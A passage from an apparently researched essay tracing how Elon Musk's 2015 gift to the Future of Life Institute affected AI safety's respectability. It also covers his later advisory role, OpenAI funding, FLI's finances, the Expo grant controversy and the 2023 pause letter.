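Money can win over people who don't care what Musk thinks. A grant pays for a student, who writes papers that other researchers can cite or attack. It also helped that most of FLI's outside reviewers were professors. A grant winner could tell their department that experts had judged the project, which sounds better than saying that Musk liked it.

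Musk's endorsement depended partly on the researchers' own. He justified the gift by pointing to the leading AI researchers who had signed the open letter, and reporters then wrote about AI risk because Musk was worried about it. Readers who treated Musk and the researchers as separate reasons for concern were counting some opinions twice. Demis Hassabis, for example, had told Musk in 2012 to add AI to his list of threats, and was one of the signatories Musk cited. But Musk had also read Bostrom and formed his own view. The size of the gift is some evidence that he held that view sincerely, but not that it was correct.

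### Tegmark's four steps

Tegmark describes AI safety becoming mainstream in four steps. The first was the Puerto Rico conference, where many researchers began to feel comfortable with the topic once they saw how many peers shared their interest. The second was the open letter. After it came out, anyone who called people worried about AI safety uninformed was also calling many leading AI researchers uninformed. The gift and the grants competition were the third step.

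Over two years, researchers published scores of technical papers on AI safety and held dozens of workshops, usually at mainstream AI conferences. FLI's grants paid for many of them, but AI researchers organised a growing share with their own time and money. At a workshop where the grant winners presented slide after slide of equations, Moshe Vardi, an AI professor at Rice University, joked that he knew FLI had established a research field once the meetings got boring.

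The growing share matters most here, because a subject that only survives on one donor's money is not yet respectable, but Tegmark gives no figures for it. He was also describing the success of his own campaign, though he does cite a Washington Post article that called 2015 the year AI safety research went mainstream. Musk apparently agreed. Tegmark reports that Musk was amazed the issue had gone from fringe to mainstream in only a few years.

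Even by Tegmark's account, the money had nothing to do with the first two steps. Tallinn paid for the conference, and the letter came out four days before the gift became public. Musk helped by attending the conference and tweeting a link to the letter, but he could have done both without giving FLI any money.

Tom Dietterich's case shows how money can influence researchers. Tegmark's book includes a photograph of Dietterich, then president of the main American association for AI research, sharing Musk's excitement moments after the announcement. Tegmark presents it as proof that Musk was not at odds with the AI community. According to GiveWell, Dietterich later won one of the grants, for a project on how AI systems can detect and explain anomalies. The grant doesn't make his excitement insincere. He had seen that there would be money for work he thought worth doing, which was what FLI had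 hoped for.

Other funders followed quickly. By early 2017, Tegmark could list three new donations of $10 million or more, for a centre on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, an endowment for the ethics of computing in Pittsburgh, and a fund for the ethics and governance of AI in Miami. He doesn't claim that these donors were copying Musk, and the last two donations were for broad ethical questions that don't depend on superintelligence. Open Philanthropy is the best case for a direct effect, since it added money to the grant round Musk funded. But it was already studying AI risk before the gift and made it a priority within two months afterward.

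### Newspapers, Twitter and polls

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) covers New York Times articles from January 1986, long before Musk's gift, to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles and found over 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three online workers read each paragraph and marked how optimistic it was and which hopes and fears it expressed, including the fear that people would lose control of powerful AI.

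The share of articles mentioning AI rose dramatically from late 2009, more than five years before the gift. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout the thirty years studied. But the share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015.

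Musk's gift can't have started this rise. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know the cause, but they note that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI scientists. Horvitz had led that meeting with Bart Selman, who later spoke alongside Musk in Puerto Rico. Horvitz had also helped to organise FLI's conference, so he was close to these events, although his findings aren't flattering to FLI.

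The study is less useful for the period after January 2015, because it covers only about a year and a half of it. The workers also found just 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, so a few articles could change the result for a single year. Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing a fear if even one worker thought it did. When they checked this rule on fears about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out didn't express the fear. The method also measures attention better than respect, because it counts a joke about Skynet the same as a sober article.

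*The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020) dates the change on Twitter more precisely. It examined tweets from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly connected AI risk with existential risk, an idea that became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. It traced the change to experts who took public positions, not to any disaster. Musk made his "demon" remark in October 2014, and that December the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) reported that he, Hawking and Bostrom's book had "the media buzzing". The gift was still a secret then, so Musk's warnings fit the timing better than his money does.

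Fear didn't dominate the public discussion of AI, however. *Tweeting AI* (2018) found that tweets about AI were more positive than usual for Twitter, and that the general public was more positive than experts. This is a little surprising if celebrities were frightening the public about something experts knew to be harmless.

Not everyone agrees that the people giving the warnings were experts. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, called them "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who speak with authority about another. Galanos followed their statements in the press from 2014 to 2018, traced their effect on government policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US, and complained that AI experts were largely absent from the debate. If Galanos is right, their fame led governments to take the subject seriously before most AI researchers had accepted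 it.

Galanos's complaint is fair about Musk and Hawking but goes too far if it includes everyone around them. Stuart Russell co-wrote the 2014 op-ed, and the founders of DeepMind signed the letter. Any reporter or official who wanted an AI expert could have gone to them. The argument is stronger as a criticism of whom people chose to listen to.

Galanos also recommended studying the links between prestigious figures and the new risk research institutes. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023) gives the example of Bostrom, who had founded one such institute and had a role at three others, including FLI. This is similar to the circularity around Musk's endorsement, because four institutes look like four independent judgements that the subject matters, but they shared some of the same people.

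By 2023, the idea that AI could cause human extinction was respectable enough for opinion polls. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a July 2023 poll in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed that statement in May 2023, and millions of people had used a chatbot by then, so the 2015 gift is unlikely to have had much effect on the answers.

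### What AI researchers thought

No survey before the gift seems to have asked AI researchers whether safety deserved more priority, so there is no baseline. The first good evidence comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. Katja Grace, who led the work, wrote in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that worry about AI was "no longer a fringe view". She based this on how many big names had expressed concern, and presented the answers of 355 researchers as a better guide to how common the concern was.

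Respondents read Russell's argument that a highly capable machine with badly chosen goals could be dangerous, and were asked whether it identified an important problem. According to Slate Star Codex, a blog by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, about 70% thought the problem was at least moderately important, but only 5% put it among the most important in the field. Nearly two-thirds said working on it now was less or much less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

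These researchers treated the problem as legitimate, but most of them would not have worked on it or advised a student to. FLI's goal had been only partly met, and FLI may not have been responsible for that progress.

The survey also asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority than it was getting. About half of respondents said yes in 2016, compared with 69% and 70% when the survey was repeated in 2022 and 2023. Most of the increase came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so ChatGPT cannot be the main cause.

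Opinion may have changed more than the difference between those figures. Researchers were asked whether safety research should get more priority than it had at the time, and the share who said yes rose between 2016 and 2022 even though the field had grown much bigger. A researcher who wanted a little more work on safety in 2016, and whose views never changed, might have been satisfied by 2022 and answered no.

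Many researchers now also take the worst outcomes seriously. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of those surveyed, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Still, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

Researchers can respect a subject without knowing much about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people who had taken graduate courses in machine learning or worked in it for at least a year. Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of Bostrom's main ideas. In another recent survey, only 3% of AI researchers gave priority to existential risks when asked to name their biggest worry about AI. The difference in wording matters a great deal, because a researcher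 can agree that a danger deserves attention without ranking it above misinformation, job losses and every other worry.

### The case that fame did harm

Famous supporters may have made AI risk look less serious to the people who knew most about AI. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, published on Slate Star Codex in May 2015, Alexander described how the objections had changed. When he first took an interest in the subject, around 2007, people told him to come back when anyone believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Gates, Hawking, Musk and hundreds of others said they were concerned, people replied that a few academics and businesspeople might believe it, but no real experts did.

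On this account, celebrity helped at first because nobody could say any longer that only cranks were worried. But it also gave critics a new argument, and Musk was an easy target. Alexander quotes a Popular Science article that said AI researchers were not installing "summoning chambers", which mocked Musk's remark about summoning a demon. Another article contrasted Musk and Hawking with Andrew Ng, who had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu.

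Ng made the best-known objection of the year when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. The comparison leaves open the possibility that the problem will be real one day, but Ng's point was that nobody can usefully work on it now, because nobody knows what the first settlements will look like.

Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars is weaker than it sounds, because overpopulation builds up slowly and people would see it coming. If Bostrom is right, a dangerous machine might behave well until it is too late to correct it, so waiting for the problem to appear would be a bad plan. Ng could reply that research done decades too early will probably be about the wrong kind of machine. Some of it was, as in FLI's first round, which had few projects on deep learning.

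Tegmark says he knows that Ng cares about AI safety, but that Ng expects human-level AI to take longer and so puts nearer problems first. By his account, the dispute is about timing. Newspaper readers, who mostly saw Ng's joke and Musk's remark about a demon, would have thought the two men disagreed completely.

The same thing happened to Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University. Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, reports that the writer Ramez Naam had asked Littman and three other researchers for their views because Musk, Hawking and Gates had no expertise in AI. Littman answered that "dread predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" were not realistic. Bostrom would agree, since his paperclip machine does neither. Littman was rejecting the version of the argument seen in films. Famous people had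 done a lot to spread that version, even if reporters simplified what they said.

Some of the people who had gained from Musk's fame were tired of it by then. In *What AI researchers say about risks from AI*, published on FLI's website, Krakovna (2015), one of FLI's founders, complained that the media "relentlessly focuses" on Musk, Hawking and Gates. Four months earlier, FLI had been showing off the coverage of Musk's gift on the same website.

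Krakovna was recommending Alexander's article, which answered Naam by listing AI researchers who had spoken about extreme risks or a coming leap in machine intelligence. Alexander included only full professors at good universities who had highly cited papers, or very well-respected scientists at large companies, and each had to have made several strong statements. Two of the twelve people he listed, Alan Turing and Irving Good, were dead. The living included Russell, Shane Legg of DeepMind, Richard Sutton, and Marcus Hutter, who later won one of FLI's 2018 grants.

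Alexander's list disproves the claim that no real expert was worried, but it can't show how many were. He accused Naam and others of quoting the same few hand-picked sceptics, though he had also picked the names on his own list. At least one of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, wasn't afraid. He expected machines to replace people and looked forward to it.

Some researchers on the list had taken up the subject years before Musk's gift, so they didn't get their views from him. Andrew Davison, a professor of robot vision in London, had taken the idea of superhuman AI very seriously since 2006, and David McAllester had led a group on long-term control at the 2009 meeting of AI scientists. Russell also reported that senior people who had never expressed any concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. If many researchers were like that, changing minds mattered less in 2015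 than making it easier to speak publicly, and a letter with respected names on it could make that easier than a celebrity could.

Musk also attracted political critics. In the week that FLI announced its grants, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, held a debate on the dangers of AI. According to FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?*, Nate Soares of MIRI said that he was not asking anyone to stop working on AI. He wanted researchers to spend more than the "very little time" they were giving to making machines conform to human goals. In January 2016 the think tank nevertheless gave its annual Luddite Award to the alarmists who were predicting an AI apocalypse, of whom Musk and Hawking were the most famous.

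Tegmark says that before 2015, mainstream researchers had dismissed talk of AI risk as Luddite scaremongering. A year after the gift, a lobbying group gave Musk a Luddite prize, although he sold cars with automated steering. A lobbying group's prize is poor evidence of what AI researchers thought, but it shows that the insult was still in use.

AI researchers had a practical reason to dislike the publicity as well. For his 2023 thesis, Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. They said hype could harm their research because it raised hopes and fears beyond what they could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating a little when they applied for funding.

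The harm doesn't seem to have lasted. Ng and Yann LeCun, whom Alexander names as the sceptics that journalists always quoted, both attended FLI's second conference in January 2017. The surveys also show researchers becoming more favourable to safety work after 2016, though they might have done so sooner without the talk of a demon and killer robots.

### Donors and the direction of the field

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argued that AI safety grew out of overlapping communities interested in effective altruism and existential risk. Members of these communities run the online forums, give the career advice, make the forecasts and judge the prize competitions, and wealthy donors who share their outlook pay for much of this work. The field may therefore look like an independent body of experts, although it partly consists of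 people who agreed from the start.

If donors pay only for research on a danger they already believe in, outsiders have a reason to discount the findings. This is a serious problem for the idea that funding makes a field more respectable. A finding that the danger was small would also be awkward for the field, because its funding depends on donors believing in the danger.

Musk's gift is a fairly weak example for this criticism, because he had no formal part in choosing the projects and the winners included mainstream academics such as Manuela Veloso. But a good part of the money went to Bostrom's joint centre and to effective altruists, so the grants strengthened the existing circle as well as bringing in new people. Open Philanthropy has spent far more on the field since then, so the criticism applies much more to it than to Musk.

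Public money would have been neutral, but there was almost none for AI risk research in 2015, so anyone who wanted to do it needed a donor who already cared. The fair complaint is about how long the field kept depending on such donors.

### Without the gift

Much of what drew attention to AI risk at the time would have happened without the gift. The 2014 op-ed and Bostrom's book came out months before Musk promised any money. The conference would have gone ahead, and almost everyone there would probably still have signed the letter. Musk would still have been famous and worried about AI, so the headlines would have been much the same.

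AI would also have kept improving without the gift. Galanos traces the recent excitement about AI to deep learning, particularly a 2012 paper on recognising pictures in ImageNet, a huge database. In 2016 a DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Each advance made the risks of advanced AI seem a little less remote. When Tegmark first met Russell, Russell told him that progress in AI had persuaded him that human-level machines were a real possibility this century. The same progress could have persuaded other researchers too.

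Without Musk's gift, there would have been no competition for grants. The money gave academics a reason to propose work on AI safety, and about 300 teams did so within weeks. Nobody had known there were so many. GiveWell thought it fairly likely that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, but far from clear that most would.

If Musk hadn't given the money, another donor might have run a similar grant round later. Open Philanthropy was the obvious candidate, and by August 2016 it was willing to give more than $5 million to Russell's new centre at Berkeley. That suggests a delay of perhaps one or two years, though its staff might have moved more slowly without Musk's round to learn from.

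If an unknown donor had given the same $10 million, the grants would have paid for the same students and papers. FLI might have had fewer applicants without Musk's fame to publicize the competition, but critics would also have had no famous billionaire to mock. Tallinn had been funding this kind of work for years with little publicity, though he gave much less. An anonymous gift would probably have made the research about as respectable among AI researchers as Musk's did. It might have done less to persuade other rich donors, who were the most likely to be impressed by his name.

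The effect of a delay of a year or two would have depended on how the field grew. If the first researchers recruited the next ones through their students and workshops, a smaller start in 2015 could mean a noticeably smaller field today. If people came mainly because deep learning was working so well, the difference might have disappeared by about 2018. The surveys can't settle this, because AI Impacts ran the first one more than a year after Musk gave the money.

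## Musk as adviser and donor from 2015 to 2022

Musk was still on FLI's scientific advisory board in December 2022, nearly eight years after he announced the $10 million gift. In that time he signed FLI's letter on autonomous weapons, went to its second conference, and promised not to help build such weapons. He also gave FLI another $4 million through his foundation, though he put far more money into OpenAI.

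### The advisory board

The Register's *Hawking and friends* (2015) noted that Musk and Stephen Hawking sat on the board with the actor Morgan Freeman. An archived Wikipedia article on FLI listed Musk as one of 14 members in March 2022, and Fortune still called him an adviser that December.

None of them mentions any advice he gave. FLI's profile of Musk describes his companies and his warnings about AI, and it still calls his car company Tesla Motors, the company's name until 2017. Some other advisers, such as Stuart Russell, were scientists with relevant knowledge, but Freeman and Alan Alda served as science communicators. So a seat on the board could mean little more than lending FLI a well-known name.

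FLI's directors and officers had the formal power. ProPublica lists them for every year from 2014 to 2024, and Musk is never among them, so he had no vote. Jaan Tallinn, FLI's other important early donor, has been a director for most of that time. Musk could still have had informal influence, since a small charity has good reason to keep its largest donor happy.

### The autonomous weapons letter

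In late July 2015, less than a month after FLI announced its grants, Musk signed an open letter calling for a ban on some autonomous weapons. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). Russell and another AI professor, Toby Walsh, presented it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, and FLI helped to organise it, as Tegmark announced in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

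The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition covers a small armed drone that searches for people who fit a description, but not a cruise missile, because people choose its target.

The signatories thought such weapons were years away, not decades. Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no rare materials, so every major army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would soon get them too. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could save soldiers' lives, but said it could also make governments more willing to go to war. They wanted a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control", a phrase that Heather Roff had just received an FLI grant to define.

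The point about cost is a good reason to want a ban, but also a reason to doubt that one would work. Inspectors can look for enriched uranium, but a drone that needs permission to fire and one that doesn't may differ only in their software. The signatories answered that chemists and biologists had supported successful treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Many ingredients for those weapons also have ordinary uses, so a ban can do some good even when it is hard to police.

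This letter called for more than FLI's January letter, which had only called for research. But it called on governments to act, so Musk didn't have to give money or change anything at his companies. It also drew little on his expertise, because its most distinctive argument was that AI researchers didn't want weapons to tarnish their field, and Musk was not an AI researcher.

FLI probably gained more than Musk did from his signing the call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Huddleston (2015) named him in the headline, *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons*, although the article described him as one of many signatories. Tegmark counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and 11,000 other people within about a day of the announcement. Stop Killer Robots (2015) later gave a total of 20,171, including 2,981 researchers. Demis Hassabis, whose company Musk had tried to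 stop Google from buying, also signed. He and Musk agreed about these weapons despite their disagreement over who should build advanced AI.

### OpenAI

In December 2015 Musk, Sam Altman and a group of researchers announced OpenAI, a new nonprofit laboratory. Its backers, including Musk, said they had committed $1 billion but expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. Musk gave $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), or about $44.8 million, according to his deposition. Either figure is around four times his pledge to FLI.

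Musk's gift to FLI paid for outside researchers, most of them at universities, to study how to make AI safe, while his donations to OpenAI paid for people to build AI. The argument for funding OpenAI is that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have a careful nonprofit among the leaders than to leave Google without a serious rival. Musk later gave much the same reason in court.

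One objection to starting a new laboratory with rich backers and some of the best researchers is that it gives the others a reason to hurry. If Bostrom is right that people need to solve the control problem before anyone builds a superintelligence, hurrying is dangerous, and a few million dollars a year for safety research would not make up for it. Whether this objection holds depends on how far ahead Google was and whether it would have slowed down without a competitor, which nobody could have known in 2015.

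OpenAI also raises a fear Musk had expressed earlier, that reckless developers would use safety research as cover. OpenAI does safety research while building more capable systems, so it is much closer to what he described than an independent professor with an FLI grant, who has no AI product to defend.

Still, unlike grants, a laboratory could test safety ideas on the most advanced systems and let its founders decide when to slow down or what to keep secret. Musk had some power over those decisions as one of OpenAI's first co-chairs, alongside Altman, but he had none at FLI.

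The two commitments also differed in their terms. FLI had to spend $10 million on research grants, and anyone could check the list of winners. Once it had spent the money properly, its obligation would be met. OpenAI's founders had made a promise about what kind of organisation it would be, which has no end date and is much harder to value in money. There is no sign that Musk fell out with FLI over how it used his money, but he sued OpenAI. He accused its leaders of betraying a shared vision of a nonprofit dedicated to humanity's benefit, according to Scripps News' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*.

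On May 18, 2026, the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, so they never decided whether OpenAI had wronged him. Musk called the result "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

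### Asilomar and the 2018 pledge

By January 2017, when FLI held its second conference at Asilomar, on the California coast, Musk was both a donor to safety research and a co-founder of an AI laboratory. Altman also attended, and the guest list, Future of Life Institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017), describes him as having "co-founded OpenAI with Elon Musk".

The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop AI. FLI kept a statement only if at least 90% of the attendees agreed with it. Musk endorsed the list, and several of the principles applied to him directly. One was that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Another was that investment in AI should come with funding for research on making it beneficial, and his gift to FLI had paid for such research. A third was that superintelligence should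 benefit all of humanity rather than one state or organisation.

Signing the principles was nominally a bigger commitment than signing the weapons letter, because Musk now had a laboratory whose conduct people could compare with what he had signed. But it bound him to little in practice, since the principles have no deadlines and nobody checks whether signatories follow them. The 90% rule also favoured statements that rivals could interpret differently. Someone who had started a laboratory because he distrusted Google could sincerely endorse cooperation on safety while believing that Google was the one likely to cut corners.

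In July 2018, FLI published a pledge on lethal autonomous weapons. Its signatories again asked governments for laws against such weapons, but this time they also promised not to help develop, make, trade or use them. Musk signed it, as did all three founders of DeepMind.

The pledge came closer to restricting Musk's business than anything else FLI asked him to sign. SpaceX already launched satellites for the American military, which the pledge allowed because it covered only weapons that kill people without a human decision. It would have ruled out building such weapons later, but it could not be enforced, so breaking it would have damaged only his reputation.

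### The Musk Foundation's $4 million

In 2021 the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million, the first gift from Musk after the 2015 pledge that appears clearly in public records. Intellispect's copy of the foundation's tax data lists the purpose as supporting research and initiatives "for safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future". The first half of this statement is almost word for word the mission FLI announced at its launch in 2014.

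Unlike the 2015 money, a gift for FLI's whole mission could pay for staff, conferences, or work on nuclear weapons. The line in the tax filing may leave out some conditions, but on this evidence the second gift was much less restricted than the first.

The $4 million gift was also small by Musk's standards. It was 2.5% of the roughly $160 million the foundation gave away that year. The largest gifts were $55 million to a children's hospital and $54 million to the X Prize Foundation for a carbon-removal competition. Musk's fortune had grown to $227 billion by February 2022, and $4 million was less than 0.002% of that. The $10 million pledge had been almost fifty times larger as a share of his wealth.

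The foundation's tax form listed no employees and only three directors: Musk, Matilda Simon, and Jared Birchall, who ran Musk's family office. Many grantees dealt with Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player who had won more than $18 million. According to *Elon Musk donates USD5.7 billion*, a Bloomberg report from February 2022, Musk had enlisted Kurganov to keep in touch with grantees and consider their proposals.

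Kurganov was active in effective altruism. He had co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a group of poker players that recommends charities, and advised the Forethought Foundation, a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Many effective altruists prioritize AI risk, so he looks like a natural link between Musk's foundation and FLI.

This link is a guess, though. The recipients Bloomberg connected with him were mostly projects near SpaceX's base in Texas, a climate competition and some Covid researchers. Neither Bloomberg nor Fortune reported that he handled the FLI grant. Fortune found few obvious signs that effective altruism had affected Musk's giving. Some of the money in Texas went to murals, and Alixandra Barasch, a marketing professor who studies effective altruism, told Bloomberg that murals don't do much good by the movement's standards.

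FLI was one of the few recipients that fit the movement's priorities. But Musk had known Tegmark since 2014 and had supported FLI before any report that Kurganov, a poker player, worked for him, so he already knew about the institute. Kurganov may have encouraged the gift or handled the paperwork, but the simplest explanation is that Musk gave again to a charity he already advised.

*Elon Musk reportedly wanted to entrust his fortune to a 34-year-old* (Prater, 2022) summarised a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that Musk had wanted to put Kurganov in charge of giving away his fortune. Birchall objected, reportedly telling Musk, "Elon, you can't." Kurganov stopped advising Musk around the start of June 2022 and was no longer at the foundation by July.

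### Vitalik Buterin's gift

In the same year, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. That was more than 66 times what Musk had pledged in 2015.

FLI could not sell all of it at that price. It recorded losses of $123.6 million on asset sales in 2021 and $90 million in 2022. If all these losses came from Buterin's cryptocurrency, the gift was worth about $450 million to FLI, more than a hundred times Musk's $4 million.

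FLI reported $670,530,459 in contributions for 2021, of which Musk's $4 million was about 0.6%. Buterin gave $665.8 million, and Musk gave about 85% of the remaining $4.73 million or so. Quoted alone, the first percentage understates Musk's importance to FLI and the second overstates it.

The 0.6% is also much more reliable than the 85%. The 85% comes from subtracting one very large number from another, so a small error in the value of Buterin's gift changes it a lot. If FLI recorded the cryptocurrency at a value $1 million lower, donors other than Buterin gave about $5.73 million, and Musk's share of that falls to 70%. He was almost certainly the largest donor after Buterin that year, but his exact share is uncertain.

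The filings don't show when the $4 million arrived, which partly determines how much it mattered. FLI spent only $468,809 in 2020. If Musk gave before Buterin, his gift was enough to fund FLI for more than eight years at that rate, but if he gave afterward, it was a small addition to an enormous sum.

### How FLI's dependence on Musk changed

FLI's tax filings don't name its donors, but they give a fairly good idea of how much it relied on Musk's money. It received $12.8 million in contributions from 2015 to 2019. If Musk paid his whole $10 million pledge in those years, which the yearly totals suggest but don't prove, he supplied about 78% of that total.

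FLI's revenue fell about 80%, from $2,383,219 in 2019 to $482,479 in 2020. This was its lowest revenue since 2014 and probably typical of its income without Musk. Excluding his $10 million, FLI's revenue over the previous five years was $2.8 million, or about $560,000 a year, close to the 2020 figure. Open Philanthropy gave FLI $176,000 in general support for 2020, more than a third of its revenue that year.

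FLI cut its spending by almost two-thirds and ended 2020 with a surplus of $13,670. It still had savings and was not about to run out of money, though the savings may have been the last of Musk's restricted gift. FLI had run an ambitious research programme with Musk's money, but it was still tiny, and its officers and staff were still unpaid.

| Period | Contributions from all donors | Musk's part |
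|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | $12.8 million | Up to $10 million, or 78% |
| 2020 | $481,825 | At most 63%, probably little or nothing |
| 2021 | $670.5 million | $4 million, or 0.6% |
| 2021, without Buterin | About $4.7 million | $4 million, or about 85% |
| 2022 | $21,898 | Unknown |

Buterin's money ended this dependence. FLI paid its first salaries in 2021, and by 2022 it was spending about $2 million a year on pay. FLI calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions (Future of Life Institute, *Finances*). The same page mentions Musk's "seed funding" for the first grants programme but not the $4 million he gave in 2021.

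The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported $21,898 in donations for 2022, even less than in 2020, yet it granted $372.7 million to other charities. Musk can have given it no more than $21,898 that year, but within months people were arguing about whether FLI was speaking for him.

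## The 2023 pause letter and Musk's own AI company

On January 13, 2023, the Swedish anti-racist magazine Expo reported that FLI had promised $100,000 to a foundation run by the editors of a far-right news site. Expo's headline included both Musk's name and the term "pro-nazi". Nobody has shown that Musk knew about the grant, but he was FLI's best-known donor. Two months later, FLI called for a pause in AI development, and reporters again wanted to know how far the institute spoke for him.

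### The Expo affair

The site was Nya Dagbladet ("The New Daily"). Expo described editorials that questioned the Holocaust, and one in which an editor urged readers to vote for a violent neo-Nazi group in Sweden's 2022 election. The editors were setting up a foundation to support "independent journalism". When a county official doubted that the foundation could run on its roughly $9,500, the editor-in-chief replied that an American foundation had approved a further $100,000. As proof, the editors later gave the county a letter signed by Tegmark as FLI's president. This made the letter a public record, and Expo obtained it.

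Expo questioned Tegmark in mid-December. He answered that FLI had "not approved grants to any person or organization in Scandinavia", and stopped replying once Expo showed him the letter. FLI later said that Tegmark's mother had died on the day Expo first wrote.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023) describes a seven-step grant process. At the third step, FLI decides that it intends to make a grant, and at the fourth it tells the applicant. It then investigates the applicant further and sends a binding contract only at the sixth step. By this account, the Swedish foundation reached the fourth step in August 2022. FLI rejected it in November, without having paid it anything, after finding that Nya Dagbladet endorsed "ethnopluralism", the doctrine that ethnic groups should live apart.

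FLI may plausibly have made a careless first check and a better second one, but it makes the letter sound more tentative than it was. VICE World News, which had a copy, reported that in it Tegmark confirmed the $100,000 and said FLI would pay it once the editors had registered their foundation. Most applicants would take that as a promise with one condition, and the editor-in-chief clearly did. The November date also rests on FLI's word. If it is right, FLI dropped the grant before any journalist asked about it.

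Tegmark's brother, the journalist Per Shapiro, had written for Nya Dagbladet, which raised the question of nepotism. FLI said that the site had never paid him and that the proposal included no money for him.

In a statement on an online forum for effective altruists, Tegmark also called the headline's reference to Musk "unfair and misleading", because Musk was one of many prominent supporters and "plays no role in our grantmaking decisions". He told VICE World News that none of Musk's money would have gone to the Swedish foundation.

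The statement about grant decisions fits the rest of the evidence. Musk had no formal part in choosing the winners even in 2015, when the money was his. Expo correctly called him an adviser and a donor, and didn't claim that he had approved the Swedish grant.

The statement about his money is harder to test. FLI could not have spent the 2015 gift on Swedish journalism, but the Musk Foundation gave its $4 million in 2021 for a much broader purpose, and a charity's general funds mix together. But FLI had $537 million in net assets at the end of 2021, almost all of it from Vitalik Buterin, so it could have provided $100,000 without Musk's money. Buterin's name would have been more accurate in a headline about FLI's money, though far fewer readers would have recognised it.

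### What the signatories of the pause letter wanted

FLI's next and much bigger controversy came in March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In an open letter published by FLI and dated March 22, the signatories called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Narayan, Hu and colleagues reported in *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* that the signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. If the laboratories refused to stop, the signatories wanted governments to make them.

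The pause letter asked for much more than FLI's January 2015 letter, which only called for research. Anyone who signed the 2023 letter was telling the leading AI companies that they were going too fast.

More than a thousand people had signed the letter by the time Narayan and colleagues wrote their story. They included Musk, Stuart Russell, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Sam Altman had not signed.

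Some of the strongest criticism came from researchers whose work FLI had cited in support of the letter. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen research on ethical AI at Google. She said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it had used to train the model, so a rival that wanted to obey the letter could not have been sure where the limit was.

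Mitchell's larger objection was to the letter's priorities. She thought it took many questionable ideas for granted and promoted a story about AI that "benefits the supporters of FLI", while people were already suffering from AI systems with racist or sexist biases. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said. Emily Bender, Mitchell's co-author on the cited paper, called some of the letter's claims "unhinged".

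Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, another researcher FLI had cited, had a different objection, mostly to what the letter emphasised. She had written about how present-day AI could affect decisions on climate change and nuclear war, and said that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those dangers worse. FLI could easily agree with that, since it also works on nuclear weapons.

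Tegmark replied that people should take both near and distant risks seriously, and that citing researchers meant only that they supported the sentence citing them. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in California and whose work FLI had also cited, stood by the letter. He told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely but devastating events.

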